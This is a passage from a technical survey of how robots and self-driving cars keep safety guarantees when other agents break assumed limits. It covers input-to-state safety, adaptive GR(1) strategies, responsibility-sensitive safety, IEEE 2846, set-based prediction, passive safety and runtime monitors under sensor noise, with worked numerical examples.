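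For example, a robot in a corridor might back away from a person. Its designers assume that she walks towards it at no more than 1 m/s, and they want a gap of at least 0.5 m, so h is the gap minus 0.5 m. The robot backs away at a speed of 1 − 2h, so α is 2 per second. If she jogs towards it at 1.6 m/s, δ is 0.6 and the gap shrinks to 0.2 m at worst. At 2 m/s she reaches the robot. If she slows to 1 m/s before reaching it, the gap recovers towards 0.5 m under the same controller, and the shortfall halves about every 0.35 s.

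The guarantee also requires that the machine can carry out the controller's commands. To keep the 0.2 m, the robot must move at 1.6 m/s. If its top speed is 1.2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.4 m every second until she reaches the robot. A larger α gives a smaller loss but requires faster reactions, which sensor and motor delays limit.

The two cars have this problem, because the follower brakes at no more than 6 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower cannot match it, and the inequality fails. The loss is still limited, because the leader eventually stops. If the leader brakes from 20 m/s to a stop at 6.1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 0.5 m more than the proof allows for, and at 7 m/s² it shrinks by 4.8 m more. A 3 m margin covers leaders that brake at up to about 6.6 m/s².

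### Adapting to the assumptions that still hold

Speeds and distances are measurable quantities, but many assumptions in written specifications are about events that happen again and again. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) consider specifications in which every assumption and guarantee has this form. In one example, a cleaning robot must visit every room again and again, on the assumption that every door opens again and again. If one door stays shut for good, the robot satisfies the specification even if it cleans nothing.

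A second example, a coin game, shows that even a sensible strategy can fail in this way. In each round the system shows heads or tails. The environment sees this, then shows heads or tails or sits the round out. The assumptions are that the environment shows both heads and tails again and again. The guarantees are that the two sides match on each of them again and again.

To win against every possible environment, the system must eventually settle into a fixed routine of showing heads until the environment shows heads, then tails until the environment shows tails, and so on. If the environment stops showing heads, the system shows heads forever and never gets another match, although it could still match on tails. If the system instead gave up waiting after a while and switched sides, a hostile environment could always show the opposite side, and both assumptions would hold without a single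 match.

Earlier methods made static strategies more robust, but still treated the environment as hostile. Krishna and colleagues also want the system to be "graceful", meaning that it always leaves the environment able to fulfil the assumptions made about it. Majumdar and colleagues require the same. With existing techniques, the time needed to compute a strategy that is both robust and graceful grows doubly exponentially with the number of assumptions and guarantees.

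Krishna and colleagues therefore compute a library of strategies, one for every subset of the assumptions. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible if only those assumptions hold. In the coin game, the strategy for "only tails" always shows tails, and the strategy for both assumptions is the routine above. The algorithm tries sets of guarantees from largest to smallest, and for each one tries sets of assumptions from smallest to largest. When it finds a strategy, it stores it for those assumptions and for every larger set that contains them and has no strategy yet. All the strategies are graceful and stay in the region from which the system can still satisfy the original specification. Computing the library takes exponential rather than doubly exponential time.

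The system then has to determine which assumptions still hold, such as that a door will keep opening. No monitor can settle this, because a door that has been shut for an hour may still open later. Krishna and colleagues instead give each assumption a score between 0 and 1, starting at 1. At each step the door stays shut, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 − α, where α is a decay rate. When the door opens, the monitor resets the score to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1, so the score falls more slowly next time. If the door keeps opening at intervals below some fixed limit, the score converges to 1, and if the door stays shut for good, it converges to 0. The monitor works without being given the limit.

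The experiments start α at 0.5 and set λ to 0.9. With these values, a door that opens every tenth step has a score below 0.01 before its second opening. After 20 openings, the score falls only to 0.57 between openings, and after 50 only to 0.98. But a door that has opened reliably can then stay shut for a long time before its score becomes low. If the door shuts for good after 20 openings, the score takes 74 steps to fall below 0.01. After 50 openings it takes about 1,800 steps, and after 100 about 350,000, which is four days at one step per second.

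The software uses a mixture of the strategies in its library. At each step, it computes a probability for every subset of assumptions, which is high if all the assumptions in the subset have high scores and all the others have low ones. It then picks a strategy at random with these probabilities.

The strategy affects what the environment does, which affects the scores, which affect the choice of strategy. To break this circle, Krishna and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the software uses the same strategy for many steps in a row. The proof relies on a correction term, 1/ln(3 + t) at step t, which shrinks very slowly and prevents the software from settling on one strategy too early.

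The main theorem states that, with probability 1, the mixture converges to the library's strategy for the assumptions that really hold. However, an early random choice may lead the system into a part of the game where less can be guaranteed, and the theorem guarantees only the best result for the part where the game ends up.

The theorem also requires the environment to be non-adversarial, which means that it meets two conditions:

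- The set of assumptions that the environment fulfils again and again doesn't depend on the system's strategy, as long as the system is graceful.
- Against any fixed strategy, each of these assumptions recurs within a bounded number of steps.

An environment that shows tails in every second round and sits out the other rounds meets both conditions. An environment that always shows the opposite of the system's choice does not meet both, because the system's choices determine which assumptions hold.

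### What the experiments found

Krishna and colleagues compared their tool, Grace, with a combination of earlier robust and graceful methods on 12 small problems. The games had 12 to 54 states, with two or three assumptions and as many guarantees. Grace was faster on eight of the 12 problems, and the table shows five of the results. The times exclude translating the specification into an automaton, a first step that both tools share. The last column shows the average number of steps, over 100 simulated runs, until the probability of the right strategy rose above 99% and stayed there.

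| Problem | Assumptions and guarantees | Grace | Earlier methods | Steps to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 and 2 | 6.6 s | 1.4 s | 193 |
| Lift | 2 and 2 | 6.3 s | 2.4 s | 97 |
| Lift | 3 and 3 | 275 s | 390 s | 198 |
| Scheduler | 2 and 2 | 7.0 s | 13.4 s | 124 |
| Scheduler | 3 and 3 | 2,787 s | more than 3,600 s | 274 |

The computing times support the claim that Grace scales better, although it is slower on several of the smallest problems. The last column is harder to accept because it doesn't fit the published formulas. Suppose only the tails assumption holds in the coin game. At step 193 the correction term is 0.19, which limits the probability of the "only tails" strategy to about 93%, even if the monitors are completely certain. With this correction, the probability would take more than 10²⁰ steps to reach 99%. The prototype may use a term that shrinks faster, but the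 convergence proof relies on the slow one. The figures also come from simulated environments that eventually settle into satisfying a fixed set of assumptions, so they don't show how well the method works when that set keeps changing.

### What a hostile agent can do

All these methods work best when breaches are rare, small or unrelated to what the machine does. A hostile agent can choose its breaches to do the most damage.

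An adversary needs k + 1 violations in quick succession to defeat (k,b)-resilience. In the four-cell game, a leader that breaches the assumption in every round causes a crash in the fourth round. The optimally resilient follower survives three rounds longer than one that has closed the gap to a single cell, but the leader decides when the crash happens. The leader can also commit a larger breach than any the designers listed.

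Input-to-state safety covers any number of breaches, even a continuous one, as long as δ/α stays below the distance to contact. A hostile agent therefore has to make a larger breach to defeat the guarantee, because repeating small ones isn't enough. In the corridor, the person has to move towards the robot at 2 m/s or more. Where physics limits the size of a breach, designers can make the buffer large enough for that limit, and the guarantee then holds against a hostile agent too. But this again assumes limits that no agent can exceed, and it takes up just as much space as making that assumption from the start.

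Soft requirements offer no protection against a hostile agent. In the DCSYNTH example, continuous requests from devices 5 and 6 could keep the other four waiting indefinitely without breaking any rule.

The adaptive strategy can do worse than the static one. Suppose the environment in the coin game always shows the opposite side from the system. The static system shows heads forever, so the environment shows tails forever, and the system satisfies the specification because one assumption fails. The adaptive system keeps trying both sides, so the environment keeps showing both. Both assumptions hold, but the sides never match, so the system violates the original specification. Neither system gets a match, so the static one's only advantage is that it satisfies the specification. This may matter in a larger system if other components rely on the specification as written.

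A less extreme opponent can distort the monitors' results by behaving well at first, just as it can distort Fisac and colleagues' confidence value. The robot may then keep waiting for a door that no longer opens.

### What limits the size of the problem

The adaptive method needs a strategy for every subset of the assumptions, and its algorithm solves a game for every combination of assumptions and guarantees. That makes 64 games for three assumptions and three guarantees, and about a million for ten of each. Each game also gets harder as the number of assumptions grows. In the scheduler problem, going from two of each to three of each multiplied Grace's computing time by about 400.

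For machines that move continuously, the main obstacle is the size of the grid. With steps of 0.5 m for gaps up to 50 m, and steps of 0.5 m/s for speeds up to 30 m/s, two cars need about 360,000 states. A third car adds another gap and another speed, for a total of about 2 billion. Computing resilience values takes little more computation than solving an ordinary game, but the ordinary game is already too large. Samuel and colleagues show that their controllers approach the best possible resilience as the grid gets finer, so using a coarser grid to save time may also reduce resilience.

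Input-to-state safety doesn't need the grid, because the controller evaluates only h and its rate of change. Designers instead have to find a suitable h and prove that the machine's motors and brakes are strong enough to keep the inequality true.

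## Assigning responsibility to the agent that breaks the rules

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that no controller can be safe against everyone. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can have other vehicles in front of it, behind it and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car cannot escape, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. The paper calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and no action on such a road meets that definition.

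Assuming wider limits on other agents' behaviour doesn't prevent every collision. Even a 43.3 m gap, which is long enough if the leader stops instantly, doesn't protect the follower from a lorry that hits it from behind. Some designers therefore promise only that their car will never cause a collision. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this argument and applies the promise over a horizon of one or two seconds.

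In differential game logic, too, a leader that brakes harder than its limit loses the game, even if the follower runs into it. Responsibility rules also put the leader at fault, but they give the follower duties once the leader has broken its limit.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors work at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. The researchers observe that nobody could drive while preparing for the worst case, so human drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other, which RSS turns into numbers.

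The first number is a safe following distance. In the notation of the two-car example, with A as the hardest the follower may accelerate before it reacts, the formula is:

safe distance = v_f·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v_f + A·ρ)²/2b − v_l²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula differs from the earlier one because the follower may be accelerating when the leader starts to brake. During the response time ρ, the follower covers an extra A·ρ²/2, and it then has to brake from the higher speed v_f + A·ρ. With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, A = 3 m/s² and both braking limits at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 33.3 ≈ 15.6 m, compared with 10 m for a follower that holds its speed.

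RSS defines a similar safe distance sideways. A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close in both directions, and the correct reaction, which RSS calls the proper response, depends on which distance became unsafe last:

- If one car was following another and the gap became too short, the rear car may accelerate at up to A for the time ρ and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than B.
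- If the cars were side by side and one drifted towards the other, both must stop moving towards each other after the time ρ.

A car that fails to give the proper response before an accident is responsible for it. Suppose a car cuts in from the next lane at 20 m/s, 5 m ahead of another car. The cars were already too close lengthwise when the sideways distance became unsafe, so the car that cut in should have stopped its sideways movement. If it then brakes and the follower hits it from behind, the car that cut in is still responsible.

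Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that no cars collide if all of them always give the proper response. Each car starts in a situation that isn't dangerous, and whenever a situation becomes dangerous, the proper responses prevent a collision until it is safe again. A car works out its response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit. This works because no two responses conflict. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

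The RSS distance is easy to build into a shield. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues put a shield around pre-trained driving agents in a simulator. When the gap falls to the RSS distance, the shield replaces the agent's action with braking. They caution that the shield can't ensure a return to a safe state in every situation, for example when other vehicles change their behaviour abruptly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a KeYmaera X proof that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions, and derives run-time monitors from the same model.

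### The duty to make up for another driver's breach

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader brakes harder than B, the proof fails and there may be an accident. RSS therefore also requires the controlled car to take evasive action when the other driver has not given the proper response, if it can do so without endangering anybody else.

To check this, the car assumes the other car will keep its current acceleration until it stops. It then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision under this prediction and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous. After the cut-in with a 5 m gap, for instance, it predicts the other car will stay at 20 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² then restores the RSS distance in about 1.2 s.

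The prediction is much weaker than a worst case, so the follower may crash if the other driver brakes hard during that 1.2 s. The duty also covers only manoeuvres that are legal under RSS, which may not involve braking harder than B. Suppose the leader brakes at 8 m/s² when the follower is 15.6 m behind. A follower that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² hits the leader at about 5.8 m/s. If its brakes can reach 9 m/s², it could stop with 8 m to spare, but RSS doesn't require this, even when the road behind is empty. The limit protects any car behind, whose driver may assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s².

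A second gap concerns crashes that the car cannot avoid. Suppose a lorry pulls out at 5 m/s, 18 m in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s with vehicles on both sides. Even if the car brakes immediately at 6 m/s², it needs 18.8 m to match the lorry's speed, so it has no legal evasive manoeuvre. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the written definitions limit only the car's sideways movement. Read literally, they allow the car to hit the lorry at a closing speed of 15 m/s, although braking after half a second would cut this to about 10 m/s. Any sensible design would brake, but the requirement to do so has to come from outside the blame rule.

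In some crashes, none of the vehicles that collide is responsible. For example, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower, boxed in by traffic, hits the stationary vehicle. The follower isn't responsible, because RSS allowed it to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't part of the collision.

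RSS makes a similar assumption about people the car can't see. A car passing a parked van can assume a limit on how fast a hidden person moves towards the road, so it can drive faster than the 30 km/h of the worst-case design. If the assumed limit is low enough, the car doesn't need to slow down at all.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

All of this depends on the values of the limits, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. The nearest thing to a common reference is IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, which published the current edition, 2846-2022, in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment called 2846a adds more scenarios and road users. Its approved draft was on sale in May, and IEEE planned to issue the final version that summer.

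For each of a set of common driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. These include pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles with human or automated drivers (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). The assumptions concern how road users move, and in a status report on the draft, IEEE (2021) named speed, heading, rate of turning, braking capability and response time.

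For the two cars, a designer who follows the standard has to assume a limit on the leader's braking but still has to choose its value, such as 6, 8 or 10 m/s². A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, describes ways to find and validate such values and to update them as a scenario develops. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group warns that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

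Most of the people who write these documents also build the cars. In May 2026 the group had eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation could attend as observers. The companies know the engineering and have strong reasons to avoid crashes, but lower limits also let their cars drive closer to others and shift responsibility for some crashes to other drivers.

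### Removing illegal motions from the prediction

RSS compares distances. Another approach, set-based prediction, maps every place that another road user could legally reach. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the automated car doesn't cause any accident. The method works in four steps:

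1. For each road user, the software starts from the measured position and speed, including the measurement error.
2. It calculates all the positions that the road user could reach in each future time interval, given limits on acceleration and turning.
3. It cuts away positions that the road user could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, such as driving on the wrong side of the road.
4. It accepts a planned path for the automated car only if the path never touches any of the remaining areas.

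The software also adds imaginary road users in places that the sensors can't see. Because it restricts motions instead of listing them, if the designers forget a rule, the predicted area is too large, which is a safe error. The software can also widen the lanes slightly, since drivers often stray over the markings.

The software can switch off each rule separately for a single road user. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT* web page, Koschi and Althoff's tool removes an assumption for a road user as soon as it detects that they have violated it. The predicted area then grows to include the motions that the assumption had excluded, which leaves the automated car less room to drive.

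For example, suppose the automated car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car and needs 4 s to clear the junction. The speed limit is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. If the software assumes that the other driver obeys the limit, the oncoming car can cover at most 56 m in that time, so a gap of 60 m is enough. But if the oncoming car is travelling at 16 m/s, the software drops that assumption. If the other car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it could cover 88 m in 4 s, so the automated car has to wait.

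As with other methods that widen the adversary model after a breach, the correction may come too late, for example if the oncoming driver starts to speed when the automated car is halfway across the junction. Koschi and Althoff recognise that a collision may be unavoidable when others don't behave as predicted. The usual safeguard is to keep an emergency trajectory ready from the previous planning cycle. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) do this in *SANDRA* for a car whose driving decisions come from a large language model, and stress that how strong the guarantee is depends on how accurate the predictions are.

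Koschi and Althoff tested the prediction in a BMW 7 Series in real traffic, where it ran fast enough to replan 50 times a second. They describe it as robust to the rule violations that occurred in those tests. The tests show that the software can cope with ordinary violations, but a limited number of drives can't show how it copes with rare ones.

### Passive safety for robots

A robot in a hospital corridor can't rely on traffic rules, because the people around it may not follow any. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead proves passive safety, meaning that if a moving obstacle touches the robot, the robot has already stopped.

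Suppose the robot moves at speed v, takes a time ρ to react and brakes at b, and no person moves faster than V. The robot needs v·ρ + v²/2b to stop. This takes a time ρ + v/b, during which a person walking towards it covers up to V times as much. So the robot may keep its speed only if the distance to every person is more than:

v·ρ + v²/2b + V·(ρ + v/b)

For a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s², with ρ = 0.5 s and V = 2 m/s, the distance is 4 m. If the robot moves at 0.5 m/s instead, the distance is about 2.4 m.

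The proof drops most of the road models' assumptions about people, who may change direction at any moment, walk on the wrong side of the corridor, ignore the robot or try to get in its way. It still assumes that nobody moves faster than V and that the robot's sensors and brakes stay within their stated error limits. If somebody runs at the robot at 3 m/s from 4 m away, the robot is still moving at almost 0.5 m/s when they collide.

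Passive safety would be impractical on a motorway. A car travelling at 20 m/s, with the braking and response time of the two-car example, would have to stay about 158 m from any vehicle that could move at 30 m/s. The distance is this long because the formula accounts for the other vehicle turning round and driving straight at the car. Traffic rules exclude such behaviour, which makes shorter distances possible.

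Passive safety also allows a robot to stop right in front of a cyclist, even if the cyclist then can't avoid a crash. Mitsch and colleagues call this going "kamikaze", and prove a stronger property that requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. The table shows the four properties they verify.

| Property | What the robot ensures | What the proof assumes about moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
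| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | There are none |
| Passive safety | It has stopped before any contact | A maximum speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others room to avoid it | A maximum speed, a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | It has stopped before contact in the areas it is responsible for, such as its front and sides | A maximum speed, and responsibility for hitting the robot from behind |

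A robot that also leaves people room to stop relies on more assumptions about them. For a cyclist who rides at 5 m/s, takes 1 s to react and brakes at 3 m/s², it must leave an additional 5 + 25/6 ≈ 9.2 m. If the cyclist reacts more slowly, that room is no longer guaranteed to be enough, though the robot will still have stopped before contact.

### How often drivers exceed the limits

A breach rate only makes sense for a particular limit, since far more cars can exceed 6 m/s² than 10 m/s². Koschi and Althoff's tests and the proofs of RSS don't give the rate for either limit. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, which is 1.5 s of driving. The RSS paper's best-supported claim about ordinary driving is the general one that drivers commonly keep much less distance than they need to stop, and so depend on the car ahead not stopping instantly.

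Developers can take their limits from recorded traffic. Researchers have used the uniD dataset, which records the movements of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles on a university campus, to derive bounds for the kind of assumptions that IEEE 2846 requires. But the breach rate within such a dataset partly reflects how the developers chose the limit. It is zero if they chose the highest recorded value and one observation in 100 if they chose the 99th percentile.

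Other drivers may brake harder in future than any driver did in the recorded data. Suppose a developer records 1,000 emergency stops and uses the hardest as the limit. If later stops come from the same mix of drivers, cars and roads, the chance that the next one is harder is 1 in 1,001. A fleet whose cars encounter 100 emergency stops a day would see one that exceeds the limit about every ten days.

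Rare breaches are also easy to miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if an event has probability p, the chance that 1/p independent samples contain no instance of it is at least 13.5%. The chance is about 37% when p is small. So if drivers exceed a limit once in 1,000 hours on average, there is roughly a one in three chance that 1,000 hours of recordings will contain no breach. They use this result to argue that developers can't prove a car safe by counting miles. The same argument applies to testing whether drivers stay within the limits in their own model.

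### Blame and injury

The main objection to responsibility rules is that they don't prevent injuries. In one example from the RSS paper, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car isn't responsible.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would stop 5 m short. The responsibility rule allows both speeds.

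Responsibility also depends on the chosen braking limit. If the leader in the two-car example brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower hits it, the leader is responsible under a limit of 6 m/s². Under a limit of 8 m/s², the leader has done nothing wrong, and the follower should have kept a longer gap. Lowering the limit can therefore reduce the number of crashes for which a manufacturer is responsible while increasing the total number of crashes.

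The number of fatal crashes depends on how often other agents break the shield's assumptions. Suppose leaders exceed the assumed limit once every 1,000 hours, one breach in 100 causes a crash, and one such crash in 100 is fatal. That makes one fatal crash every 10 million hours, which is a tenth of the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for human drivers but 100 times the rate they want for machines. The automated car would not be responsible for any of these deaths.

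Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse. A car that allows for every possible breach blocks traffic and confuses other drivers, which can also cause accidents. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving plus permission to drive assertively, and the permission matters because a car that never merges is of little use. Koschi and Althoff argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and say that most probabilistic methods offer none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that their evasion duty requires the car to prevent some crashes that others cause.

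Another reply is that the rules would prevent injuries if everybody followed them. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes putting a version of RSS into driver assistance systems, so that cars with human drivers would also brake in time. This could reduce breaches by drivers who follow too closely. The formal guarantee still requires all road users to comply, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out on red.

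The replies justify limiting what a car must prepare for, but not ignoring harm beyond that limit. A designer can use the responsibility rule as a minimum and still slow down near a crossing, brake at 9 m/s² when the road behind is clear, or keep a few metres more than the rule requires. These measures reduce speed and road capacity somewhat, and the responsibility rule doesn't determine how much of a reduction is worth accepting.

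## Can a broken assumption be detected in time?

A follower can respond to a hard stop by the car ahead only after its sensors detect it, whoever is to blame. This delay doesn't matter if the follower already allows for an instant stop or keeps a margin for small breaches. But fallbacks, revised limits and the RSS duty to make up for another driver's breach all depend on an early alarm.

### How late an alarm can be

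Suppose the leader in the two-car example brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. If the follower can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it must start at least 18.3 m behind to avoid a collision, and even an instant alarm doesn't shorten this distance.

Now suppose that the follower's brakes can reach 8 m/s², but it normally uses only 6 m/s². If it uses the reserve as soon as it starts to brake, a gap of 10 m is enough. If the alarm comes late, it brakes at 6 m/s² for τ seconds before it uses the reserve. In that time it covers 20τ − 3τ² metres and slows to 20 − 6τ, and it then needs another (20 − 6τ)²/16 metres to stop. After adding the 10 m it covers in the half second before it brakes and subtracting the leader's 25 m, this gives:

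required gap = 10 + 5τ − 0.75τ²

For τ = 0.5 s, the follower needs an extra 2.3 m. At 30 m/s, the same delay would cost 3.6 m.

The follower holds its speed for the first half second, so an alarm at any point in that time works as well as an immediate one. With a gap of 10 m, the monitor thus has 0.5 s to detect the breach, and with 13 m it has about 1.2 s.

The noise-free model monitor, which compares speeds every half second, just meets the 0.5 s deadline. If the leader brakes immediately after a measurement, the alarm goes off at the next one. If it brakes later in the cycle, the next check may miss the breach, but in that case the follower has spent less time at full speed and still needs less than 10 m.

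### What sensor noise adds

Sensor error makes a broken assumption harder to detect. If each measurement of the leader's speed can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, the difference between two measurements can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s. In a tenth of a second, a leader that brakes at 4 m/s² slows by 0.4 m/s, and one that brakes at 8 m/s² slows by 0.8 m/s. The measured drop could be 0.6 m/s in both cases, which would suggest braking at 6 m/s².

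Over a window of w seconds, a leader that respects the 6 m/s² limit can appear to slow by at most 6w + 0.2. A monitor that raises the alarm only above this value never gives a false alarm. A leader that brakes at 8 m/s² appears to slow by at least 8w − 0.2, so the monitor is certain to catch it only if

8w − 0.2 > 6w + 0.2, or w > 0.2 s

In general, the window must be longer than 4e/(B′ − B), where e is the largest speed error, B is the assumed limit on the leader's braking, and B′ is the leader's actual braking. The table compares this window with the time available to a follower that starts 10 m behind and has 8 m/s² in reserve.

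| Leader's actual braking | Window for certain detection | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 m/s² | 4.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 6.5 m/s² | 0.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 7 m/s² | 0.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |

Mild breaches take longer to detect but leave more time to react. The alarm may come too late only when the leader brakes at less than about 6.15 m/s², and an extra 0.8 m of gap lets the follower stop behind such a leader without any alarm. A small margin can therefore cover the breaches hidden by noise, while the monitor covers the rest.

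The result depends on accurate sensors. With errors of up to 0.25 m/s, the window for 8 m/s² grows to 0.5 s, which is all the time available. Many sensors also have no strict error limit, so any threshold will sometimes give a false alarm. A monitor that checks 20 times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will give an average of 72 false alarms in 1,000 hours. If leaders exceed their limit only once in that time, nearly all the alarms are false. A longer window reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

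*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends that designers state each monitor's assumption, signal, update rate, threshold, response and deadline. For the follower, the signal could be the leader's speed, measured 20 times a second. The response is to brake at 8 m/s², and the deadline is 0.5 s after the leader starts to brake.

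### Monitors that allow for uncertainty

In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer extend their safety proofs to machines with imperfect brakes and sensors. For brakes and other actuators, the model allows the physical effect to differ from the command by up to Δ. The monitor checks whether some disturbance within this limit explains the measured change. Suppose the follower commands 6 m/s² of braking, with Δ = 0.5 m/s². If it slows by 2.8 m/s in half a second, its brakes delivered 5.6 m/s² and the check passes. If it slows by only 2.6 m/s, they delivered 5.2 m/s² and the check fails. The fault then lies with the follower's own brakes or tyres rather than the leader.

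Sensor noise is harder to handle because the monitor has no access to the true values. It checks whether some pair of true values, each within Δ of its measurement, fits the model. The real values may be a different pair, so the safety proof also requires the controller to choose actions that are safe for every true value within Δ of the measurement. If the follower measures the leader's speed as 20 m/s, it has to allow for 19.9 m/s, which would shorten the leader's stopping distance by 0.33 m. The follower also needs a further margin because the next measurement brings a new error. Mitsch and Platzer leave the design of such controllers to other research.

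A monitor that compares only consecutive measurements can miss a gradual change. Over n steps, the true value can drift by up to 2Δ(n + 1) from what the model predicts. At 20 measurements a second, the follower's monitor has to allow an apparent speed drop of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 m/s from one measurement to the next. A leader that brakes at 8 m/s² slows by only 0.4 m/s between measurements, so it could pass every check until it stops.

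Mitsch and Platzer solve this with an estimator that tracks the range of possible true values from one measurement to the next. In their example, an intruding aircraft flies at a constant speed, and Δ is 0.1. Suppose the measurements are 0.55, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70. Consecutive measurements never differ by more than 0.2, so the simple monitor accepts them all. But the first three put the true speed between 0.50 and 0.55, and the fourth puts it at 0.60 or more, so the estimator reports a violation.

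The follower can apply the same idea by storing one number, the lowest speed the leader could have if it had respected its limit. This number falls by 6 m/s every second. After each measurement, the follower replaces it with the measurement minus 0.1 if that is higher. The alarm goes off when a measurement plus 0.1 is below the stored number. This is equivalent to checking windows of every length at once.

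In simulations with random sensor errors, the monitor for a train passed 98% of the steps that complied with the model and none that didn't. The monitor for a water tank passed 93% of the compliant steps, but 6% of the steps it passed were violations. The theorems also assume that sensor errors never exceed their stated bounds, which can also fail.

Like the monitor, the shield can act too late. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) points out that a filter that treats an estimate as the true state may intervene after the machine has entered the unsafe region. The paper's filter includes the estimator's uncertainty in the game and treats unexpected measurements as an opponent's moves. In simulations, it nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with an ordinary filter. However, its guarantee applies to each instant separately. With a 1% chance of failure at each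 of 100 independent instants, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Errors at neighbouring instants are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but the theorem doesn't give it.

### When each kind of assumption shows a breach

A leader's braking shows up in its speed within a few measurements. Other assumptions take longer to test.

| Assumption | What reveals a breach | Earliest detection |
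|---|---|---|
| Braking or acceleration limit | A change in speed | A fraction of a second after it starts |
| Maximum message delay | A message that doesn't arrive | When the stated delay has passed |
| Maximum reaction time | A late response to an event | When the stated time has passed after the event |
| Obeying a traffic rule | A forbidden action | Often only when the agent breaks the rule |
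| Number of agents nearby | An additional agent | When the sensors pick it up |

Nobody can measure a driver's reaction time until something happens that requires a reaction. In the earlier example of passive friendly safety, a robot leaves a cyclist 9.2 m, enough to react within 1 s and then brake to a stop from 5 m/s. If the cyclist hasn't braked after 1 s, the robot can detect that its assumption was wrong. But by then only 4.2 m are left, which is the cyclist's braking distance, so any further delay leads to a collision unless the robot can move away.

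Some rule violations are predictable. A car that approaches a red light at 14 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² needs 16.3 m to stop. If it is still at full speed any closer than that, it will cross the line, and a monitor can report this 1.2 s in advance. A driver who swerves into the next lane without signalling gives no comparable warning.

### Turning rules into formulas

To monitor a rule automatically, designers have to write it in a language that a computer can evaluate. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses one called signal temporal logic (STL). STL's simplest formulas compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "the gap is more than 10 m". Designers combine these with "and" and "not", and with "always", "eventually" and "until" over stated time intervals.

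For example, a rule might require a driver who cuts in to restore the safe distance within 2 s:

always ( cut-in → eventually within 2 s: gap > safe distance )

STL also gives each formula a robustness value, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it doesn't. For a comparison such as "the gap is at least 15.6 m", this is the distance from the threshold. "And" and "always" take the lowest value, because a single failure breaks them, and "eventually" takes the highest, because a single success is enough. Suppose the driver must restore a safe distance of 15.6 m within 2 s of a cut-in, but the gap grows only from 5 m to 11 m in that time. The highest value is 11 − 15.6 = −4.6, so the driver has missed the requirement by 4.6 m.

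The form of a rule determines when a monitor can report a violation. If a leader must never brake harder than 6 m/s², the monitor can report a violation as soon as the leader does so. If a driver has 2 s to restore the gap, the monitor has to wait 2 s, and a collision may happen first. If the rule sets no deadline, as with the door that must open again and again, no finite observation can show a violation.

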